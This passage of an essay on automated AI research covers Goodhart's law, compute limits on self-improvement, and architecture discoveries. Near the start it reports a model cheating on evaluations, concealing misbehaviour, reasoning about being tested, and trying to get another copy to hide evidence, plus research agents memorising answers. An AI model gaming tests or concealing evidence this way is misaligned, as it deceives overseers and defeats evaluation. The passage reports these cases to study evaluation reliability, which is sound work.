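In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, if a school pays teachers for exam results, they may spend more time on exam practice at the expense of students' education.

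An automated search has the same problem because it keeps any proposal that scores high, whatever the reason. If one proposal in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring, a search that tries 70 proposals has about a 7% chance of finding at least one that does. With 7,000 proposals, the chance is 99.9%. Running the winner again can reveal a lucky score, but it won't reveal an exploited flaw, because the flaw produces a high score every time.

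Language models can deliberately look for such flaws. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested using the same standard scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

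| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

Cheating normally counts as failure, but METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A search that used only the raw score would lack that other evidence, and would favour whichever training recipe produced the most successful cheating.

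*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a milder case in automated machine-learning research. In twelve runs, agents wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. Some of the programs contained memorized answers for the data the agents could see. When one paragraph in the instructions disclosed that the programs would also be tested on hidden data, the memorization disappeared, and so did a large gap in the raw scores. The agents may simply have followed the original instructions. The best program was still about ten times as good as the existing system on hidden data and has replaced it.

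Developers can also restrict what an agent may change. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a research system with a supervising agent that forbids changing the metric or the data, training on test data, and making up predictions. Such rules work best against kinds of cheating that someone has already thought of.

An evaluation can be flawed even if the agent can't change it. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), the agent could alter the training but not the evaluation, and it never checked whether its target was the right one. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each mattered and having people check the results between runs helped, but did not solve the problem.

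### What the score leaves out

A search can also do harm without anyone cheating, because nothing in it protects a property that doesn't affect the score. Suppose a change makes a model two points better in nine languages and ten points worse in a tenth. The average rises by 0.8 points, so the search keeps the change. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls such a reversal an inversion. Measuring the average more precisely can't fix it, because the wrong candidate really does have the higher average.

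In Narang and colleagues' experiments, transparent attention, which lets later parts of a model draw on all its earlier encoder layers, slightly improved translation but lowered the language understanding score by 17 points. A search scored on translation alone might have kept the change and missed the drop.

Validation loss can hide similar damage. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which doesn't require the attention weights across positions to add up to one. The loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but average accuracy on the 12 benchmarks fell from 48% to 32%. A search that only minimized loss would reject this design, but one that looked for faster or smaller models within a limit on loss, as some of the agent searches did, could accept it.

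Safety-relevant properties are easy to leave out of the score because many are difficult to measure. A developer might search for a recipe that improves programming results and get a model that is also more willing to hide its mistakes. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and conceal misbehaviour, which nobody would learn from a programming score alone. Adding a safety test to the score would help, but the search would then optimise for that test too, and might find a recipe that makes the model better at passing it without making the model behave better.

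Behavioural tests can often show which of two designs is better without an explanation of why, as they did for SwiGLU. Tests can also put an upper bound on how often a known kind of failure occurs. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without one, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Both conclusions hold only if the trials resemble actual use, and neither covers failures that the tests can't detect.

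A measured gain may not hold up if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI's reports of internal incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned in training to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary tests before release can't rule out the second possibility, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

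## Does the cost of experiments limit the search?

Most remedies for misleading measurements require more training runs or larger ones. An agent can write a thousand proposals in a day, but testing each one requires training a model. Even small tests become expensive when there are many of them. According to Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one B200 chip, or about $640 at the price they use. Training Grok 4 took about 20 million times as much computation as that.

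Suppose a test is convincing only if it uses 1% of the compute of a leading training run. A hundred tests would then use as much compute as the run itself. For a run of Grok 4's size, each test would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about two weeks.

If one change in twenty succeeds, the hundred tests find five improvements. If each improvement cuts training compute by 2%, the five together save nearly 10% of the compute for every later run. The search used as much compute as one full run, so it breaks even after about ten more runs of the same size. It breaks even sooner if runs grow. A run five times as large would save about half the compute the search used, and one 25 times as large would save more than twice as much as the search used, provided the improvements save the same percentage at those sizes.

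Even if proposals were free, an agent with a million ideas could still test only a hundred of them. Better proposals would reduce the number of tests needed. If one in five succeeded, 25 tests would find the same five improvements.

Developers already use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product. If each test took 1% of the compute of a final run, that 90% would be enough for 900 tests per final run.

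### Can more thinking replace experiments?

If AI systems take over research, the supply of research labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study what happens then. In their model, research output F depends on compute for experiments, K, and on research labour, L, which can come from people or from AI systems:

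F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

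The table shows how many times research output grows when compute stays fixed, labour increases and γ is one half.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping because the researchers are all waiting for experiments. The third row corresponds to a case in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times faster. Such a limit prevents endless acceleration, but a decade of progress at today's pace would still take only about four months.

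To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 data points on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The more compute per employee a company added in response, the higher its σ.

Measured this way, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. At that value, a company buys six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halves relative to that of labour.

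Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its leading model. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

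The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while an experiment of leading size became more expensive. In both versions, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If they were buying units of compute, they were substituting compute for staff as it became cheaper, but if they were buying experiments of leading size, they spent more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

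We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources probably count different things as experiments. A constant error would matter little in the first version, but the second is more sensitive to the assumption, because a constant ratio implies that the number of leading-size experiments never changed.

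The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu priced compute. Calculating the price differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 instead of above it, though too close to 1 to rule out either answer.

### When does progress speed itself up?

Even if experiments were free, improvements might become harder to find. Researchers summarize these diminishing returns in a parameter called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Software is more efficient when a system needs less compute to reach a given ability.

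The parameter r is λ/β. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while each doubling of efficiency divides the pace by 2^β because it uses up some of the easier ideas.

Once AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. Each doubling therefore multiplies the pace by 2^λ/2^β. If r is above 1, this factor is greater than 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. Each doubling takes more time if r is below 1, and the same time if r is exactly 1.

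Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values both above and below the threshold.

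Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. This calculation assumes full automation, no shortage of compute or data, and an r that doesn't fall.

The speed depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on r. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1, because research is hard to divide among many people.

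Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would put r above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. According to Whitfill and Wu, an earlier survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that returns might be high enough, but that the evidence was imperfect and mixed.

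The need for experiments can reverse these conclusions. Ho and Whitfill also measured research input at OpenAI directly. They estimated that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold, and that compute accounted for two thirds of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96 when staff and compute grow together. If only labour grows, and σ is 1, research input grows just a third as fast as labour. The effective r is then about 0.32, and the estimates from published papers fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, all well below 1.

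Other errors could push r either way. Developers made past efficiency gains while their compute was growing rapidly, and some of those gains, like the transformer's, depend on scale. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower when compute is fixed. But company data leave out academic researchers, whose numbers probably grew more slowly. Including them would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r. Smarter systems might also each contribute more than an ordinary researcher, which a simple count doesn't capture. The formula comes from studies of whole economies growing by a few percent a year, and it absurdly predicts that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress instantly.

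### Has acceleration begun?

Cunningham and colleagues look for signs of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems make progress speed up even if human labour and compute stop growing. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain from more capable AI × capability gain from better software > 1

They use 1 for the first value, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own pace, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research, which is about 15% more research for each point.

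The observed gain is lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the latest models.

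The threshold is uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Their conclusion that feedback is not yet strong enough is therefore rough, and modest changes to the inputs could reverse it.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. This means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Chan and colleagues report that the share was only 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did a quarter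 of the tasks but the rest all waited for the same chips, progress might barely speed up.

Automation may also advance unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures. Improving one part of a process can't save more than that part's share of the total, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. Progress could look impressive for a while and then stall on the part that takes many resources to test.

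Outsiders can't measure most of this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on what share of research AI has automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They also report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

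A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), models how AI labour replaces human labour but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it doesn't fill the gap.

Companies could produce better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

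### Getting more from each experiment

The simplest way to use less compute per experiment is to run smaller tests. If the convincing test in the earlier example took 0.1% of a leading run instead of 1%, the same compute would be enough for a thousand tests. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this by multiplying the number of possible experiments by a factor x, which is 1,000 if results carry over from runs a thousandth of the size. A fixed x gives only a one-time increase, so if leading models keep growing and tests have to grow with them, the number of tests per unit of labour can still fall too low. To avoid this limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

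Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws as evidence that extrapolation from very small runs already works. Those laws predict the loss of a larger model with the same design, which is easier than predicting whether a new design will keep its advantage. The optimizers that lost most of their lead over AdamW show how unreliable the second kind of prediction can be.

A search can also stop weak candidates early. Suppose it trains 64 candidates for 1/64 of a full run each. It drops the worse half, doubles the training of the others and repeats until one candidate has had a full run. This takes as much computation as four full runs, instead of 64. Li and Talwalkar's random search worked in a similar way, but only on small networks. The search may reject a design that starts slowly, such as the mixture of softmaxes.

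ASI-Arch tested its designs in three stages, combining smaller tests with early elimination. By the rule of 6 operations per weight per token, training all 1,773 designs at the final size would have taken about 190 times as much computation. But nobody knows how many designs the first stage wrongly rejected, because the researchers didn't train the rejected designs at the final size.

More efficient training should also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, a test that reaches a fixed level of ability needs a quarter of the compute after a year. This helps a search that can keep working at that level. But a developer that uses the saved compute to build a more capable leading model will need more capable test models as well. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms then improve the tests and the final run in equal proportion,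 so the number of tests at the leading model's size stays the same. Past data can't show how much efficiency alone would help, because compute and efficiency grew together.

Experiments take time as well as money. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading models can take three months or more, and that adding researchers doesn't shorten them. Developers can keep improving an existing model through post-training instead of starting again, but it is unclear how far this can go.

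### Predicting results instead of measuring them

An AI system might predict which experiments would succeed, so that developers run only the promising ones. Lin and colleagues used such predictions to train a language model to propose better changes to architectures, training objectives and optimizers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every proposal, and they calculated that measuring 25,600 proposals with real training runs would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

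They let another language model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the results instead:

1. The researchers ran 100 real experiments and gave GPT-6 Sol the records.
2. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, proposed changes to various small language models.
3. GPT-6 Sol predicted how much each change would lower the loss, and reinforcement learning used the prediction as the reward.
4. At three points during training, the researchers ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the measured results to the records.

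The procedure used 200 real runs to train on about 24,600 proposals. Running the experiments and making the predictions cost about $40,000, and the reinforcement learning raised the total to $56,000.

Lin and colleagues then tested the trained model with real experiments on tasks it had not seen. On ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte of text. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by 0.0065, and those of the untrained Qwen model raised it by 0.0079. The trained model also did better than GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that the researchers had left out of training. But 39% of its proposals made the target model worse, so developers would still have to test them.

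The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given two proposals for the same task, GPT-6 Sol picked the better one 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such predictions can still help train a model, because reinforcement learning averages over thousands of them.

Without new experiments, the predictions eventually became worse than guessing. In a version that kept only the first 100 records, accuracy fell from 72% to 37% as training continued. The proposing model had learned to make the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated, another case of Goodhart's law. For example, one optimizer change had a predicted gain of about 1 on the researchers' scale but a real loss of 1.46. The share of such proposals for that family of models rose from 30% to 79% in the version without new records, but fell to 8% in the main version after the first new measurements.

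Prediction therefore reduces the number of experiments but doesn't eliminate them. Lin and colleagues also tested individual proposals rather than whole research campaigns. The method was practical because each real run trained a small model. If each of the 200 runs needed 1% of the compute of a leading training run, together they would need twice that run's compute.

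## Does understanding make the search work better?

When every test requires a training run, a search gains a lot from better proposals and from small-scale tests that predict large-scale results. An explanation of why designs work might supply both. In December 2017, researchers argued publicly about how much the field needs such explanations at the machine-learning conference then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google said there that machine learning had become alchemy, as Synced (2017) reported. He objected that researchers relied on methods they didn't understand.

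Facebook's Yann LeCun replied that the charge was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, partly because they could prove more about other methods.

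In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi calls the problem one of teaching. He asks for simple experiments and simple theorems, rather than more theory, so that researchers can pass on what they have learned.

LeCun's examples show that engineering can start without a theory, but they are weaker evidence of how far it can go without one. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error for more than a century. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the highest efficiency that any heat engine can reach between two temperatures, a limit that no number of trials could have established.

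### A good method with a doubtful explanation

Batch normalization, one of Rahimi's examples, rescales the numbers inside a network during training. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images in a batch, the method subtracts their average (5) from each and divides by their standard deviation (2.24), which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Two trainable weights then let the network stretch or shift the result. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and used it to match the best ImageNet classifier of the time with 7% of the training steps.

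They also explained why it should work. Whenever training changes one layer's weights, the inputs to the next layer change too, so that layer has to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and designed their method to reduce it. Other researchers soon repeated the explanation as fact. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in ACM Queue that the original paper never specified how to measure the shift.

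Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They added random noise after the normalization, with an average and spread that changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network with no normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. They also measured the shift as the change in each layer's gradient when the earlier layers were updated, and found that batch normalization often made it larger.

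Their own explanation is that the method makes the loss smoother. The slope at one point is then a better guide to the slope nearby, so gradient descent can safely take larger steps. If this is right, other ways of rescaling should help too, and three alternatives did perform about as well. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another explanation, that the benefit comes partly from separating the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently.

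Ioffe and Szegedy therefore found an extremely useful method by following an idea that was probably wrong. An explanation can help a search just by suggesting something worth testing, but whether it is true matters more when deciding what to try next. Someone who believed the original explanation would look for ways to keep each layer's inputs even steadier, and Santurkar and colleagues' results suggest that this would achieve little.

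### A layer designed for a missing skill

Interpretability research contributed to a more deliberate design. Researchers studying trained transformers had found induction heads, attention components that find a word's previous occurrence and copy whatever followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that this copying accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

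Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to investigate the weakness of a rival architecture. State-space models update a running memory as they read, which takes much less computation than attention on long texts, but they were worse at predicting language. The paper gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears among random letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2".

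The existing models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what comes right after a particular token and comparing tokens that are far apart. They then designed a layer, H3, to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the input multiplied by three different weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. S is a short memory that holds the last few tokens, and D is a long memory that can keep what it receives until the end of the text. When the layer reads "2" in the example, S still holds the "a" before it, so the first multiplication lets the 2 into D. The same multiplication keeps out the 4, which follows "c". When "a" appears again, the second multiplication releases the stored 2.

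The first two columns of results below come from two-layer models. The last column comes from models with about 125 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
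| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

One diagnosis reduced the gap to the transformer from at least 3.4 points of perplexity to 0.4. Fu and colleagues then trained models with up to 2.7 billion weights, and the largest reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for another group's transformer of the same size. But these larger models all contained two attention layers, which can do the recall themselves. The last two rows of the table suggest that they do, because with two attention layers, the older design that had failed both tasks came within 0.2 points of H3.

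A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Zoology*. They trained H3 and similar designs without any attention layers and found that these still trailed transformers. At about 360 million weights, H3 had a perplexity of 10.38 and the transformer 9.44. Tokens that complete a fairly rare word pair from earlier in the same text made up only 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On those tokens, H3's perplexity was 4.81 and the transformer's 1.98.

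So a layer with a nearly perfect score on the recall task was still poor at recall in real text. The task was too easy because it had one question per input, always at the same position, and used only a handful of symbols, while ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues built a harder version and proved that designs like H3 must get wider as texts get longer, whereas attention doesn't. They then added attention only at the positions where a pair of tokens repeats, which closed 97.4% of the gap.

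Fu and colleagues were right about the missing skill but overestimated how well their task measured it. Because they had named the skill, later researchers knew what to check when the layer fell short. They could not have learned that from a perplexity of 21.0 instead of 20.6.

### Small tasks as a guide to large models

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), by Michael Poli and colleagues, turns this approach into a general method called mechanistic architecture design, or MAD. MAD tests new architectures on small artificial tasks, such as recalling and compressing information, and uses the scores to choose which ones to test in larger experiments. Poli and colleagues checked the method by training more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Scores on the small tasks correlated with perplexity in models trained with the best split of compute between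 model size and training data, and several combinations of attention with other layers beat the plain transformer at scale.

A correlation across many designs helps sort candidates, but any single design may be an exception. A search that tried to maximize these scores could also produce many layers like H3, which do well on the tasks but less well on text.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used harder tasks and found a simple addition to the transformer. He started from a weakness in how attention handles recall. In a text of the form "A B … A", the model should predict B after the second A. When it processes the first A, it can't yet see the B that follows, so one attention layer has to copy A into B's position and a second has to find that position later. Attention can compare every pair of positions in a text, so using it just to copy information to the next position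 is wasteful.

A Canon layer does the copying directly. It adds to each position a weighted mixture of that position and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers at position t, and each number in the list has its own four weights. Allen-Zhu put these layers at four places in every transformer block, which increases the number of weights in a small model by less than 0.5%.

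One of Allen-Zhu's tasks gives the model a shuffled list of links between items and asks which item is k steps after a given one. The model has to answer without writing out the steps. An ordinary transformer got almost no answers right at four steps, but with Canon layers it got more than half right at eight. When Allen-Zhu trained models on real text at a scale typical of university research (1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens), most of the benefit for ordinary transformers was indistinguishable from the noise between runs.

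A search that used such runs as its proxy would probably have thrown the idea away. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later *Physics of Language Models* paper, repeated the comparison with at least ten times as much text, of better quality. These are the results after a trillion tokens:

| Weights | MMLU score without Canon | MMLU score with Canon | Training text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
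| 3 billion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much less text the new model needed to match the old model's final score. Canon layers slow each training step by about 13% in a simple implementation, so training time falls by closer to 20%. Faster code has since reduced the slowdown to about 3%.

The evidence is good but comes from the inventor's own tests. He trained each design at two learning rates without repeating runs under different random seeds, and MMLU scores moved by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints. The new models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain reflects both changes together. The largest run took about 5 × 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of the estimated total for training Grok 4. The saving showed no downward trend with size in transformers, but in a model with gated linear attention it fell from 62%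 at the smallest size to 24% at the largest.

Results on the small tasks had also predicted a finding about competing designs. Gated DeltaNet, the refinement of DeltaNet mentioned earlier, corrects its memory in a more elaborate way than gated linear attention does. At equal size, it scored up to 1.1 points higher on a set of benchmarks. After Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both, the difference was at most 0.3 points. Much of the elaborate mechanism's advantage apparently came from helping to pass information between neighbouring tokens, which a far simpler part can do. A search that compares only complete designs would attribute the advantage to the wrong component and might run many experiments to refine it.

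The same models had a weakness that their benchmark scores didn't show. Allen-Zhu gave them five people's birth years, mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of the years. Transformers answered at least 99.5% correctly, while the linear designs ranged from 72% to 98%, even though many of them had matched or beaten transformers on the benchmarks. This agrees with what Arora and colleagues had found in smaller models. On a two-step question about birth years, almost every model did no better than guessing, so even runs that cost about $100,000 each couldn't show which architecture learns that skill fastest. Training on the artificial tasks can show this because the data contain plenty of examples, and each run takes 100 to 1,000 times less compute.

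*Primer*'s evolutionary search had found nearly the same component in 2021, when it added a short convolution to the attention layers. Allen-Zhu learned of this only after releasing his first version. Because he thought of the layer as a general way to move information between neighbouring tokens, he had a reason to try it outside attention too, and the benefits of the different positions added up. His copying explanation was incomplete, though. It applies mainly to the first few layers, but Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the improvement in multi-step reasoning. He now thinks most of the improvement comes from later layers, where the extra connections help a model build longer chains of reasoning on shorter ones.

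### Settings that carry over to larger models

Theory may be most practically helpful in setting the learning rate, whose best value usually changes as a model grows. Guo and colleagues trained an agent to learn from past results how that value changes. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, instead derives part of this pattern mathematically.

Consider a unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. An optimizer such as Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the inputs are all about 1 and the changes push in the same direction, one step changes the sum by about

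n × η

With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, the sum changes by 1. In a network ten times as wide, the same learning rate changes it by 10, which may make training unstable. Dividing the rate by ten brings the change back to 1. The weights' random starting values need a different correction because they partly cancel when added. Their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so when the width grows tenfold, the starting weights in the middle layers should be divided by about 3.2. The full theory gives separate rules for the first, middle and last layers, which keep every layer learning at a useful pace at any width.

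A developer who follows these rules can tune a narrow model and use the same basic settings in a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, extended the rules to Adam and tested them on translation, language models and images. In the best-known test, they tuned a model with 40 million weights and applied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model beat the published model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run.

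The theory predicts that the best base learning rate stays the same across model widths, which is easy to check by training models of several widths. If the rate drifts, either the code contains a mistake or one of the theory's assumptions has failed. The theory also makes comparisons between designs fairer. Two designs may need different corrections as they grow, and a search that gives both the same learning rate might reject the better one.

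However, the theory is mainly about width. Transfer to deeper networks is less reliable and depends on where the network applies normalization. Settings that prevent memorizing, such as the dropout rate, don't generally transfer, because their best values also depend on how much data there is. μP makes a search more accurate and reduces the compute it needs, but ideas for which architectures to try still have to come from somewhere else.

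### Does the bitter lesson count against this?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the standard argument against relying on human insight in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. From 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that use growing computation work best in the end. In chess, researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought that built-in knowledge helps in the short run but later holds back progress. He expected two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with more computation.

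Sutton's examples are about knowledge of a subject, such as how to play chess or how people form vowels. μP contains no such knowledge. Its rules would be the same for a network that processes English as for one that classifies birds, and they become more valuable as models grow. So carefully chosen scaling rules are compatible with Sutton's argument, and may even be necessary for using a lot of computation well.

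Canon layers are a less clear case because they assume that neighbouring tokens matter to one another, which is a fact about text. The assumption is weak, though, and training can set the layers' weights close to zero if it doesn't help. Sutton accepted something similar in computer vision, where modern networks keep convolutions but have dropped hand-made edge detectors. The artificial tasks depend more on human judgment, since Allen-Zhu and Poli and colleagues had to decide which skills a language model needs. That judgment shapes the test but doesn't restrict how the model learns. However, a poorly chosen task can still make the search select for the wrong thing, as the first recall task did.

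Sutton also doesn't specify how long the long run is. A developer with unlimited compute could test every idea in full-size models and would have less use for an explanation. But when a single run costs $100,000, even for a model far smaller than the leading ones, a developer has to choose which ideas to test.

### What interpretability has contributed

Most of the explanations in these cases are design explanations, including the smoother loss, the rules for width and the account of local copying. Researchers reached them through theory and controlled training runs, without working out what any particular network computes.

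Internal explanations contributed most clearly to H3, through research on induction heads. But Fu and colleagues adopted only the skill of associative recall, since H3 recalls tokens in a different way from attention. Researchers had tested neural networks on associative recall since at least the 1980s, and the work on induction heads gave a reason to think that it mattered for language models.

Later linear designs, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, kept H3's short convolution, and companies have combined each with attention in large open models such as Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next. But *Primer*'s search had already found a very similar part without interpretability, so the convolution's usefulness doesn't prove that interpretability was necessary.

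To turn an explanation of a model's internals into a better recipe, researchers have to do more work. If they found the circuit that a model uses for addition, they would still have to work out the conditions under which it forms, then test their answer by training new models. Arora and colleagues got a useful diagnosis more simply, by sorting a model's errors according to the kind of token it had to predict.

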